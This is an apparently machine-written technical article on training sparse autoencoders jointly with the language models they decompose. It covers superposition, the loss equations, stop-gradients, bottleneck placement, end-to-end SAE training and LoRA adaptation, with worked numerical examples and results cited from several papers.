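# Training a sparse autoencoder jointly with the language model it decomposes

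## What a sparse autoencoder is and what joint training changes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a larger network's activation vector, the list of numbers at one point in its computation, as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Researchers use SAEs to look for recognisable concepts inside language models. They normally freeze a finished model's weights, record its activations on a lot of text and fit the SAE to the recordings, which gives a post-hoc SAE. Joint training instead updates the model's weights and the dictionary in the same run, using at least one loss whose gradients reach both.

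### The model and its activations

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Training lowers the next-token loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. The loss is measured in nats. It is 0.69 nats for a token that the model gave a probability of one half, and 2.30 nats for a token that it gave a probability of one in ten.

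The models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector for each token position, called the residual stream, and every layer reads that vector and adds its own output to it. The stream is a running sum, so what an early layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Attention layers bring in information from earlier positions. They alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each position separately. An MLP expands the vector into a wider set of units, called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, and compresses the result back to the width of the stream. An SAE can attach to the stream or to the output of a layer.

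### Superposition

Reading a model neuron by neuron mostly fails because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied superposition, an explanation on which much of the SAE literature builds. In superposition, a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, each as a direction in activation space. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Because these directions are not exactly perpendicular, features interfere with each other, and one active feature registers as faint activity in others.

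Elhage and colleagues drew their evidence from tiny networks trained on synthetic data. One set of networks had two dimensions in which to store five features of unequal importance. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, as a pentagon. They thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

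*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an example of why rarity matters so much. In it, two features share a single number, which one raises by 1 and the other lowers by 1. The sign of the number shows which feature is present, unless both are present and cancel. If each occurs independently on 5 per cent of inputs, both are present on one input in 400. The readout has to be nonlinear, because a linear one explains at most half the variance of each feature, however rare the two become.

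### The equations

An SAE tries to undo this packing. It has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a long list of coefficients z, and a decoder, which turns the coefficients back into an approximation x̂:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

E and D are matrices, b and c are vectors of constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The columns of D are the dictionary. There are many more of them than x has entries, and most implementations keep each at length 1. A feature, from here on, means one dictionary vector together with the inputs on which it is active, that is, on which its coefficient is above zero. (Much of the literature says "latent" instead, to leave open whether the thing found is anything the model itself uses.)

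Training adjusts all four quantities to minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which raises the loss for every active feature, so training favours features that reduce the reconstruction error by more than they add to the penalty. Cunningham and colleagues (2023) used this loss in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, one of the early applications to language models. Training takes a lot of text. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues (2024) trained each SAE on activations from about two billion tokens, using the first 128 tokens of random documents. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses the same encoder and decoder.

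The L1 penalty is an indirect way of asking for few active features, and it also pulls the coefficients of the active ones towards zero, an effect known as shrinkage. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, removed it. Their TopK encoder computes all the coefficients, keeps the k largest and sets the others to zero:

z = TopK(E(x − b))

A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest feature activations for each input, so k sets the sparsity directly and the loss is only the reconstruction error. "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" used this method to train an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4 activations.

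A small example from *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), which records three colours with only two numbers, shows the arithmetic and how it goes wrong. We can place the three directions 120 degrees apart, as Shi and colleagues do, at d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). If b and c are zero and the encoder uses the same three vectors, each coefficient is the dot product of x with one direction, with negative values set to zero.

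Suppose only the first colour is present, at strength 2. Then x = (2, 0), and the dot products are 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU removes the interference by setting the two negative values to zero, which leaves z = (2, 0, 0). The decoder returns 2d₁ = (2, 0), which equals x.

Adding the second colour at strength 1 gives x = 2d₁ + d₂ = (1.5, 0.87). The dot products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The encoder keeps only the positive one, so the decoder returns (1.5, 0) and the squared error is 0.75. With λ = 0.1, the L1 penalty adds 0.15, for a loss of 0.90. The code omits the second colour and gives the first a strength of 1.5 instead of 2. If all three colours are present in equal strength, their vectors sum to zero, and no encoder could distinguish the result from an empty input.

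A slower procedure that searched for the best sparse combination would recover the strengths 2 and 1 in the two-colour case. SAE designers have mostly stayed with the faster encoder. According to Shi and colleagues, they argue that if reading a code takes an iterative search, the model's own layers may not be able to read it either. This seems plausible, but its proponents have not tested it empirically.

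### How researchers score an SAE

L0 is the average number of features active per token. In the colour example, it is 1 for both inputs. SAEs are trained to have low L0 and low reconstruction error, but these two measures are not enough to judge whether an SAE is good. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could give every activation its own vector, which would result in an L0 of 1 and no reconstruction error without finding any structure.

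The splice loss increase is how much the next-token loss rises when one replaces the activations at some point in the model with their reconstructions and runs the remaining layers on those. The size of this increase is hard to judge on its own. When Gao and colleagues spliced their 16-million-feature SAE into GPT-4, the next-token loss rose to what a model with about 10 per cent of GPT-4's pretraining compute would reach. Some papers instead report the share of the loss increase from zeroing the activations that the reconstructions avoid. The same SAE scores 98.2 per cent on this measure, because zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that almost anything looks good by comparison.

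Dead features are dictionary vectors that rarely or never activate. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90 per cent of their features died, which wastes compute and worsens the reconstruction. They reduced this to 7 per cent in their largest SAE by initialising the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding an auxiliary loss that trains dead features to reconstruct what the other features miss.

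Researchers mostly use an automated interpretability score to assess what features mean, which none of these numbers measures. A language model is given passages where a feature is active and writes a short description of the feature. Then a model given only that description predicts where the feature is active in other passages, and the score is the accuracy of those predictions. A high score does not show whether the model being decomposed uses the feature.

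### What a post-hoc SAE misses

Every post-hoc SAE of practical size leaves an error, and widening the dictionary helps less and less. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, Shi and colleagues cite a fitted curve in which the unexplained share of the variance falls towards a floor of 18.6 per cent as the dictionary widens. The floor is extrapolated beyond the widths measured, so it is not an established limit. Gao and colleagues also needed a constant term to fit their curves, and they suggest that activations may contain something close to unstructured noise, which no dictionary can compress. If so, part of the error comes from the model's activations, and better SAE training will not remove it.

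Even the part of the activations that the SAE does reconstruct may reflect the distribution of the data more than the model's computation. The loss L depends only on the activation vectors, not on what later layers do with them, and squared error weights each direction by how much it varies. Shi and colleagues describe a case from Braun and colleagues (2024) where a post-hoc SAE had placed 593 features around one high-variance direction, although scrambling that direction anywhere after the first token barely changed the model's output.

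Directions that hold little of the variance can also have a large effect on the model's output. In a 2026 report described in the same survey, Gurnee and colleagues split vectors for particular concepts into a small part, built from directions to which the model's output is sensitive, and a remainder. The small part held a median of 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. Swapping it for another concept's small part put that other concept among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, against 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder. Shi and colleagues found no replication, and the models are proprietary. Still, the result bears directly on the SAE objective, which imposes only a small penalty for losing 7 per cent of the variance.

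The next-token loss does not reward activations that split into a few readable parts. If anything, it rewards the reverse, since superposition lets a model of a given width represent more features. Interpretability researchers knew early on that they could try to train superposition away, but Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, judged that this had proved difficult and might stay impractical until far more compute became available. Joint training is a less drastic approach that leaves superposition in place but pushes the model to use it in a form that a sparse dictionary can decompose.

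### The possible arrangements

Methods for training a sparse autoencoder jointly with a language model differ in which weights each loss updates and in whether the rest of the model receives the original activation or only the autoencoder's reconstruction of it.

Training is joint only if the dictionary can influence the model as it learns, so fitting dictionaries to checkpoints from pretraining doesn't qualify. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) fitted shared dictionaries to saved checkpoints of three models of about a billion parameters. Splicing in the dictionaries' reconstructions mostly raised the loss by less than 0.2 nats, even for early checkpoints. The dictionaries follow the models' development closely, but they could not influence it because the checkpoints were already frozen.

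The reverse case keeps the dictionary fixed and trains the model. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) inserts an already trained SAE into the forward pass, then trains small additions to the model's weights to bring the output with the SAE in place closer to the original output. The influence is again one-way, from dictionary to model.

A side loss is the mildest form of joint training. The post *SAE regularization produces more interpretable models* describes a small GPT trained on the next-token loss plus the losses of several SAEs. The model still computes with its original activations, so the next-token loss sends no gradient to the SAEs. The SAE losses do affect the model, because reconstruction error depends on x as well as on x̂, and the gradient flows back through x into the weights that produced it (unless a stop-gradient is used to treat x as a constant). Lai,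 who ran these experiments, later said the field lacked a way to let features and weights inform each other without freezing one of them at a time.

A spliced bottleneck couples the autoencoder and the language model more tightly by putting the sparse code in the forward pass. The next component receives only the reconstruction, x̂, so the model loses any information the code drops. The next-token loss can then train the dictionary directly.

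In the most extreme case, a layer of the model is itself the dictionary, so there is no separate activation to reconstruct. *FactorEngram* (2026) is a recent example, though it is a memory module, not an autoencoder. It stores short token patterns as sparse combinations of shared dictionary vectors, which are trained with the rest of the model on the next-token loss plus an L1 penalty.

In the table, "dictionary" includes the encoder that goes with it, and "output loss" means the next-token loss or a close substitute.

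| Arrangement | What the output loss updates | What the reconstruction and sparsity losses update | What the next component computes with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc SAE | Model weights, in an earlier run | Dictionary only | Original activation |
| Fixed dictionary, trainable model | Model weights, or small additions to them | Nothing in this run | Reconstruction |
| Side loss | Model weights only | Dictionary, and the model weights that produce the activation | Original activation |
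| Spliced bottleneck | Model weights and, unless the scheme blocks the path, the dictionary | Dictionary and often the model weights before it, in schemes that keep such losses | Reconstruction |
| Model layer that is itself the dictionary | All weights, including the dictionary | No reconstruction loss; a sparsity penalty, if there is one, acts on the model's own weights | The layer's own sparse sum, with no original behind it |

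## How the next-token loss and the dictionary loss act on each other

A joint run with a side loss minimises one sum:

L_total = L_next + α[‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)]

L_next is the next-token loss, the square brackets contain the SAE loss from the previous section, and α is the weight on that loss. Training averages both losses over tokens. If the model has SAEs at several layers, the total loss includes one bracketed term for each.

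The next-token loss trains only the model here, while the SAE loss trains the dictionary and the layers before it. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model in which the dictionary feeds the prediction. The model predicts a coarser "concept" as well as the next token. Its objective similarly adds weighted losses to the next-token loss, one for concept prediction and one for fitting a codebook, its dictionary of concept vectors. Because the model uses predicted concepts to predict tokens, the next-token loss also trains the concept pathway.

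In a side-loss run, α matters more to the model than to the dictionary. Language models usually train with Adam or a similar optimiser, which divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size. Multiplying a weight's whole gradient by a constant therefore barely changes its updates. The dictionary's gradient comes only from the SAE loss, so even with a small α the dictionary learns at nearly full speed and keeps adapting as the model changes. The model's weights receive the sum of the gradients from the next-token loss and the SAE loss, and α sets how much the SAE loss contributes.

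### The gradient at the activation

Everything the SAE loss does to the model passes through x. The activation enters the reconstruction error twice, as the target and as the encoder's input, so the gradient has two parts. Write r = x − x̂ for the error, and let D_A and E_A hold the dictionary vectors and encoder rows of the active features only. Then

gradient of ‖r‖² at x = 2r − 2E_AᵀD_Aᵀr

The target part, 2r, moves the activation directly towards its reconstruction. In the encoder part, D_Aᵀr measures how much of the error lies along each active dictionary vector, and E_Aᵀ converts those amounts into a change in x that would alter the coefficients accordingly. Inactive features contribute nothing because the ReLU has zero slope below zero.

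Let x = (3, 4), with dictionary vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and constants b = c = 0. Suppose the encoder multiplies the first number by 1 and the second by 0.75. The coefficients are then 3 and 3, the reconstruction is (3, 3), and the squared error is 1. The target part of the gradient is (0, 2) and the encoder part is (0, −1.5), which add up to (0, 0.5). Gradient descent therefore lowers the second number, but only a quarter as fast as the target part alone would. Lowering the activation also lowers its reconstruction, so most of the gap remains.

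The language model can lower the reconstruction error by aligning its activations with the dictionary or by dropping the parts of them that the dictionary misses. The gradient formula is the same for both, as two small cases show.

As an example of alignment, suppose the dictionary has the single vector (0.6, 0.8), which the encoder also uses, and the model represents one concept as (0, 1). The coefficient is 0.8 and the reconstruction is (0.48, 0.64). The error r is at right angles to the dictionary vector, so the part of the gradient that passes through the encoder is zero and the full gradient is 2r. Gradient descent moves the activation to (0.48, 0.64), which lies along the dictionary vector. The model still represents the concept, at strength 0.8, and can raise the strength again without any reconstruction error. Later layers have to learn to read the concept from its new direction.

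The two-colour input from the previous section shows the opposite effect. Its activation was (1.5, 0.87), but its reconstruction was (1.5, 0) because the encoder missed the second colour. The gradient is again 2r, and gradient descent moves the activation to (1.5, 0). This is the activation for the first colour alone at strength 1.5, so the model no longer represents the second colour.

Only the next-token loss distinguishes these outcomes. If the second colour helped to predict the text, this loss rises and its gradient opposes the change. Meanwhile, the dictionary's own gradient moves the active vectors towards whatever they fail to reconstruct, so part of the reconstruction error disappears without any change to the model.

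This works only for active features. A feature that has stopped activating gets no gradient from the reconstruction error or the L1 penalty, and in joint training the model can drift away from it while it is off. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, noted that in noisy rectifier units, which are ReLUs with random noise added to their input, training has many chances to switch an active unit off but few to switch an inactive one on. The paper proposed raising a unit's bias whenever it activated less often than a target rate.

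### Coupling strength

One can measure how hard the dictionary pulls on the model by comparing the two gradients where they meet:

coupling strength = α‖gradient of the SAE loss at x‖ / ‖gradient of the next-token loss at x‖

with each length averaged over many tokens. At zero the dictionary has no influence on the model, and at 1 the two losses pull equally hard. In the (3, 4) example, with the sparsity penalty left out and α = 0.1, the numerator is 0.05. If the next-token gradient has length 0.5, the coupling strength is 0.1. The ratio compares sizes only. Two gradients of equal length may point the same way, in which case the SAE loss costs the model nothing, so the angle between them is worth recording too.

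The coefficient α is a poor substitute for this ratio because the ratio also depends on the scale of the activations. Suppose the activations and their reconstructions all become ten times longer. The gradient of the squared error then grows tenfold. If later layers normalise the activation before using it, the next-token loss stays the same, but a step of a given size changes the activation's direction by only a tenth as much, so the next-token gradient shrinks tenfold. The ratio is then a hundred times larger with the same α. Using one α at several layers can therefore give very different ratios if the activations get longer from layer to layer.

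### Activation shrinkage

Conversely, the model can reduce the SAE loss by shrinking its activations, without becoming any easier to decompose. Scaling the activation (3, 4) and its reconstruction (3, 3) by 0.1 reduces the squared error from 1 to 0.01. A normalisation layer that divides a vector by its length turns both (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) into (0.6, 0.8), so everything after it computes the same result. The next-token loss therefore does not change, while the coupling strength falls by a factor of 100.

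| Quantity | Activation (3, 4) | Activation (0.3, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1 | 0.01 |
| Squared error divided by the activation's length | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Squared error divided by the squared length | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Sum of the coefficients, which the L1 penalty multiplies by λ | 6 | 0.6 |
| Sum of the coefficients divided by the length | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Dividing the squared error by the activation's squared length removes the incentive to shrink activations, but dividing by the length removes only part of it, because the quotient still falls tenfold when activations shrink tenfold. The formula in the post *SAE regularization produces more interpretable models* divides each reconstruction loss by the length and does not divide the sparsity loss.

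The full correction, which divides the loss by the activation's squared length, works only if the gradient also passes through that squared length. At (3, 4), the uncorrected gradient (0, 0.5) has a component of 0.4 along the activation's own direction, which shortens the activation. Passing the gradient through the denominator makes this component exactly zero. If the code treats the length as a constant, which is easy to do by accident, the division only reduces the component by a factor of 25, to 0.016. Each step then still shortens the activation, although the printed loss appears not to depend on scale.

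The L1 penalty pushes the activation x to shrink even when the reconstruction is nearly perfect. Its gradient at x is λ times the sum of the active features' encoder rows. In the running example with λ = 0.1, the gradient is (0.1, 0.075), so a gradient descent step on the penalty lowers both coordinates of x. The coefficients grow in proportion to the activation, so dividing the penalty by the unsquared length of x cancels this effect.

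The dictionary can also lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every coefficient and doubling the length of its vectors. Many SAEs prevent this by fixing the vectors at length 1. Bayazit and colleagues instead multiply each coefficient in the penalty by the length of its dictionary vector. Neither method stops the model from shortening x.

The L1 penalty causes milder shrinkage in post-hoc SAEs than in joint training, because the activations are fixed and only the reconstructions get shorter. Suppose one feature accounts for the whole activation, at strength a. The coefficient z that minimises (a − z)² + λz is a − λ/2, so a strength of 2 with λ = 0.1 is reconstructed as 1.95. *Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs* attributes part of the reconstruction gap in trained SAEs to this effect. To show the size of the gap, it cites a case from Cunningham and colleagues in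 which splicing an SAE into layer 2 of Pythia-70M, a small open model, raised the perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of the next-token loss, so the splice loss increase was about 0.47 nats. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* traces the suppression to a conflict between the sparsity and reconstruction losses, and argues for removing the effect of the input's length from both. That advice matters more in joint training, where the losses can change the input's length.

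Three things limit how far a model can shrink its activations. Real normalisation layers add a small constant to the denominator, so shrinking a vector far enough changes their output. The constants b and c in the SAE do not scale automatically with x, although training can scale them. And if the model shortens the residual stream at one layer, whatever later layers add becomes relatively larger, which changes the model's output unless those layers shrink their contributions too. The model has even less room to shrink activations when the SAE is on the output of a single MLP, because shortening that output changes its share of the residual stream before any normalisation.

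### Stop-gradients

A stop-gradient leaves a quantity's value as it is but treats it as a constant when the gradients are computed. Placed in the reconstruction error, it decides who moves. In the (3, 4) example there are four cases:

| Constant in the reconstruction error | Gradient at the activation | Effect on the activation | Does this term train the dictionary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0.5) | Second number falls slowly | Yes |
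| The reconstruction | (0, 2) | Second number falls towards 3 | No |
| The target only | (0, −1.5) | Second number rises | Yes |
| The target and the encoder's input | (0, 0) | None | Yes |

If backpropagation treats both uses of x as constants, the SAE trains alongside the model without affecting it, so the coupling strength is zero. This setup differs from a post-hoc SAE only in when the SAE is trained.

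Stopping the gradient only at the reconstruction target is risky because the gradient that still flows through the encoder can make activations grow. It raises an activation to bring its coefficient closer to the target, but the next step uses the higher activation as the new target, so the activation rises again. This growth stops only when the dictionary learns to produce a coefficient that matches the activation.

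The literature on vector quantisation worked through a version of this problem years earlier. van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, trained autoencoders for images and sound whose encoder output x is replaced by the single nearest dictionary vector e. They wrote the squared distance between the two twice, with the stop-gradient (sg) on opposite sides:

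‖sg[x] − e‖² + β‖x − sg[e]‖²

The term on the left moves the dictionary vector towards the activation. The term on the right, called the commitment loss, moves the activation towards the dictionary vector. For an activation x = (3, 4), a dictionary vector e = (3, 3) and the paper's setting of β = 0.25, the gradient is (0, −2) for the dictionary vector and (0, 0.5) for the activation.

The commitment loss is there to stop the encoder's output from growing without limit, which can happen if the dictionary trains more slowly than the encoder. *Unsupervised speech representation learning using WaveNet autoencoders* (2019) also warns that training can diverge without this loss. So the scale of the activations can keep growing or keep shrinking, depending on where the gradients stop.

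van den Oord and colleagues found that their results did not vary for β between 0.1 and 2.0. That is encouraging, but their encoder had no job except to feed the dictionary. The activations of a language model trained with a side loss also have to serve every later layer, so there is less reason to expect the weight to be harmless.

*Straightening Out the Straight-Through Estimator* (2023) weights the term that moves the dictionary by β and the term that moves the activation by 1 − β, so a large β means the opposite of what it means in the 2017 formula. Only the dictionary adapts at β = 1 and only the network at β = 0. Joint training, as the term is used here, covers the values in between. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) let their reconstruction loss update only the dictionary, and reported that the stop-gradient on the activation was important to avoid damaging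 the model's capabilities.

### The straight-through estimator

Some sparse codes have no useful gradient. If the bottleneck replaces (3, 4) with the nearest dictionary vector, (3, 3), a slight change to (3, 4.1) still produces (3, 3). The output is constant almost everywhere and jumps where the nearest vector changes, so the gradient of a loss computed after the bottleneck can't train anything before it.

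The straight-through estimator gets past this by copying the gradient at the bottleneck's output to its input, as if the bottleneck were not there. Bengio and colleagues compared it with three other estimators for neurons that make hard on-or-off decisions, and called the copying heuristic. *Learning Product Codebooks using Vector Quantized Autoencoders for Image Retrieval* (2018) writes the trick with a stop-gradient. In the notation used here, the next component receives

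x + sg[e − x]

The value of this expression is e, and its derivative is 1 with respect to x and 0 with respect to e. The copied gradient is inaccurate for any single small step, since such a step usually leaves the output unchanged. It can still be useful over many steps, because the activation eventually crosses into the region of a different dictionary vector.

With this formula, the dictionary also gets no gradient from the loss after the bottleneck, so the 2017 objective includes a separate term that updates only e. Tamkin and colleagues use a variant that does pass gradients to the dictionary vectors chosen for each token.

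ReLU and TopK encoders don't need the estimator. While the set of active features stays the same, their coefficients change smoothly with x, and ordinary gradients reach both the model and the dictionary, but the choice of which features are active gets no gradient.

### What happens to the unreconstructed part

With a side loss, the next layer receives x, which is the reconstruction plus the error. The model can keep using the error as long as doing so lowers the next-token loss by more than the penalty. Suppose α = 0.01 and the dictionary misses a component of strength 0.5. The component adds 0.25 to the squared error and 0.0025 to the total loss, so keeping it is better for the total loss if removing it would raise the next-token loss by more than 0.0025 nats.

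The model can also keep the information and avoid most of the penalty. If it writes the component ten times more faintly, at strength 0.05, and a later layer reads it with weights ten times larger, the signal arrives intact and the penalty falls a hundredfold. Dividing by the squared length does not prevent this, because the length of the whole activation hardly changes. Interference limits how faint the component can become before later layers can no longer read it. This is a practical concern because Gurnee and colleagues found that directions with 6 to 7 per cent of the variance could control a model's output. A low reconstruction error under a side loss is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary has captured what later layers use.

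A spliced bottleneck removes the error and also changes the next-token gradient. If g is that gradient at the reconstruction, an SAE bottleneck passes E_AᵀD_Aᵀg back to the activation, so the model gets no signal through this path about directions that the active features do not read. Since the next-token loss also trains the dictionary, the scheme can work without a reconstruction loss. Coupling strength as defined above is a poor measure in that case, because α = 0 makes it zero even though the model and dictionary are very tightly coupled.

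Tamkin and colleagues calculated how much information such a bottleneck can carry when every active dictionary vector has the same fixed strength. Choosing one vector out of 10,000 conveys 14 bits, choosing 8 conveys 91, and choosing 100 conveys 804. By comparison, a vector of 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each can carry 16,384 bits. An SAE's code can carry more than a fixed-strength code because its coefficients vary. Storing eight coefficients at 16 bits each would add at most 128 bits to the 91, and a model could use small differences in strength to carry information missing from any description of the features.

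Information that does not fit through the bottleneck can still bypass it, by routes that depend on where the bottleneck is placed. Tamkin and colleagues place theirs on the output of attention heads or MLPs, before that output is added to the residual stream. This restricts what those components can contribute, but the stream itself bypasses the bottleneck and carries the token embedding and the output of every component that has no bottleneck. They left the stream unobstructed because deep networks train better that way.

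Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, put the bottleneck on the input to each MLP. The MLP can then act only on what appears in the sparse code, and they conclude that there is "no hidden channel" into it. This guarantee covers only the MLP. The attention layers in their model read the stream directly, so information that the code drops at one layer can reach a later layer through attention or stay in the stream until the final prediction.

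Placing the bottleneck on the stream itself, at every position, would close both of these routes, but attention could still collect information from many positions, each with its own code. At 91 bits per position, 500 positions hold about 45,000 bits, nearly three times the capacity of one uncompressed vector. Tamkin and colleagues may have seen a sign of this in one of their models, where a dictionary vector associated with fighting might activate on the word "the" and not on the neighbouring word "quarrel". They suspect that the network stores information at nearby tokens and retrieves it through attention when needed. If so, a feature can be part of the model's computation and still look meaningless to someone who reads only the tokens where it activates.

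## Training only the dictionary or only the model

When a jointly trained dictionary and model do well together, it is hard to tell which one adapted to the other. Experiments that freeze one and train the other separate the two contributions. They also need much less compute than pretraining, because they start from a model that is already trained.

### The cost without adaptation

Splicing a post-hoc SAE into GPT-4 degraded the model about as much as cutting its pretraining compute by 90 per cent would. Gao and colleagues had trained that SAE on 40 billion tokens, with activations from a layer five-sixths of the way through the model. They also found that, for a fixed number of active features, larger models need more features in total to reach the same reconstruction error, so the problem gets worse as models grow.

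Two of their results on GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, suggest that part of the splice loss increase is avoidable. At equal squared error and equal L0, TopK SAEs raised the next-token loss less than other designs did. When they froze the dictionary and the choice of active features and refitted only the strengths of those features, both the squared error and the splice loss increase fell. Some of the increase therefore came from badly set strengths on features that the SAE had already found.

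### Training the dictionary on the model's output

An end-to-end SAE learns from the model's output instead of from the activation. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, put the reconstruction into the forward pass of a frozen model and trained the SAE to leave the model's predictions unchanged. They compared the usual post-hoc loss with two others:

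End-to-end: KL(ŷ, y) + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

End-to-end with later layers: KL(ŷ, y) + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …) + β/(L − l) · Σ‖x̂ₖ − xₖ‖²

Here y is the original model's probability distribution over next tokens and ŷ is the distribution with the SAE in place. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for distributions p and q is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) and is zero only when they are identical. If the original model gives two continuations a probability of 0.5 each and the model with the SAE gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.2 nats, whichever distribution is taken as p. In the second formula, the SAE is at layer l of L, and the sum compares activations with the original model's at every layer between the SAE and the output.

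The gradient of the divergence reaches the dictionary through the frozen layers after it. An error in a direction that doesn't affect those layers' output leaves the divergence unchanged, while a small error in a direction that strongly affects their output can raise it a lot. The divergence would also rise if a reconstruction made the predictions more accurate, so training doesn't reward the SAE for improving on the model.

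Braun and colleagues worked mainly on GPT-2 small, with a dictionary of 46,080 vectors in the residual stream before layer 6 and about 410 million tokens of web text. The original model's next-token loss was 3.139 nats. Three of their SAEs had similar splice loss increases:

| Training loss | L0 | Features still active | Splice loss increase (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
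| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The post-hoc SAE needed about 2.5 times as many active features as the end-to-end SAE to keep the increase in loss about the same. With 42.8 active features, a post-hoc SAE raised the loss by 0.228 nats, while an end-to-end SAE with 39.7 raised it by 0.099. End-to-end runs took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but widening the post-hoc dictionary or doubling its training data made no noticeable difference, so the advantage came from the objective rather than the extra compute.

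However, the plain end-to-end SAE's reconstructions produced activations in later layers that were far from the original ones, even though the final predictions were close. The frozen layers were apparently computing those predictions in a different way, in which case the features describe a computation that the original model does not perform. Two such SAEs trained from different random seeds also learned quite different features. Adding the later-layer terms largely fixed both problems but slightly increased L0.

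Even with every model weight frozen, many different dictionaries could match the output. Joint training also lets the later layers change, which adds more ways to get a given output from a given code. The next-token loss alone does not favour readable solutions.

Braun and colleagues compared automated interpretability scores for about 200 features from each SAE. At similar L0, the features trained with later-layer terms scored no differently from post-hoc features. At similar splice loss increase, they scored higher in layers 2 and 6 and no differently in layer 10. The training objective improved the predictions without a measurable loss of interpretability, at least by this score and on this small model.

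### A short fine-tune at the end

Besides requiring extra passes through the model, end-to-end training loses two ways to save compute. A post-hoc SAE can train on stored activations, which researchers collect once, shuffle, and reuse for many SAEs. To collect them, researchers only need to run the model up to the layer they want. An end-to-end SAE needs the whole model to run at every training step. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) estimates that for six SAEs at a middle layer, these differences can multiply the compute spent on running the model by up to 48.

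The paper's alternative is to train on squared error as usual and add the divergence only for the last 25 million tokens, with this loss:

½(‖x − x̂‖² + w · KL)

The weight w is the squared error divided by the divergence, recalculated for every batch. If the squared error is 100 and the divergence is 0.2, w is 500 and both terms equal 100. The total then stays on the scale of the original loss, so settings such as the sparsity penalty carry over. The ratio between the two losses varied from 50 to 1,000 across setups, so no single fixed weight would suit them all. w needs a stop-gradient because otherwise w · KL would equal the squared error, and the divergence would have no influence.

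On Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of about 65,000 features and 500 million training tokens in total, the short fine-tune matched or beat full end-to-end training at 40, 80 and 160 active features, in about half the time. With 20 active features it did worse and had not converged. Across the experiments it reduced the splice loss increase by 20 to 50 per cent. The full end-to-end runs used a close variant of Braun and colleagues' method, with the combined loss throughout, including the squared error at the SAE's own layer, which Braun and colleagues had left out.

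Karvonen tried several other corrections. A small linear layer or a small MLP after the SAE each gave about 60 per cent of the fine-tune's benefit. A rank-2 change to the SAE's own weights, built from two pairs of vectors, gave more than half. Adding the extra layers after the fine-tune brought almost no further benefit, probably because training on squared error leaves one simple, shared fault that any of these methods can repair. For example, if the reconstruction were always slightly too short along one important direction, the decoder could lengthen it or the next layer could give that direction a larger weight, and either correction would make the other unnecessary.

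A smaller splice loss increase did not reliably mean better features. SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs, includes sparse probing, which checks whether single features track known concepts, and RAVEL, which checks whether editing features can change one fact about something, such as a city's location, without changing the others. A third test removes a misleading cue from a classifier by switching off the features that carry it. After fine-tuning, ReLU SAEs improved on sparse probing and RAVEL but got worse on the third test. TopK SAEs improved on the third test and got worse on RAVEL, but most of their changes were small.

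SAEs trained end-to-end from the start did notably worse on several of these tests, despite having similar splice losses. Karvonen suggests that the cause may be training on consecutive tokens instead of shuffled ones. A larger batch should reduce that problem, but when Karvonen raised the batch size from 2 to 32 sequences in the fine-tuning stage, the scores hardly changed. Full end-to-end training may instead find different features, which may be closer to the model's computation and harder for people to use.

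### Training the model around a frozen dictionary

The opposite experiment keeps the SAE as it is and lets the model adjust. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* does this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. Each weight matrix W stays frozen, and training adds a product of two thin matrices to it:

Wx + ABx

The rank r is the number of columns in A and rows in B. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, which has a million entries, rank-64 adapters have 128,000 trainable numbers and rank-1 adapters have 2,000. Training minimises KL(ŷ, y), the same divergence Braun and colleagues used.

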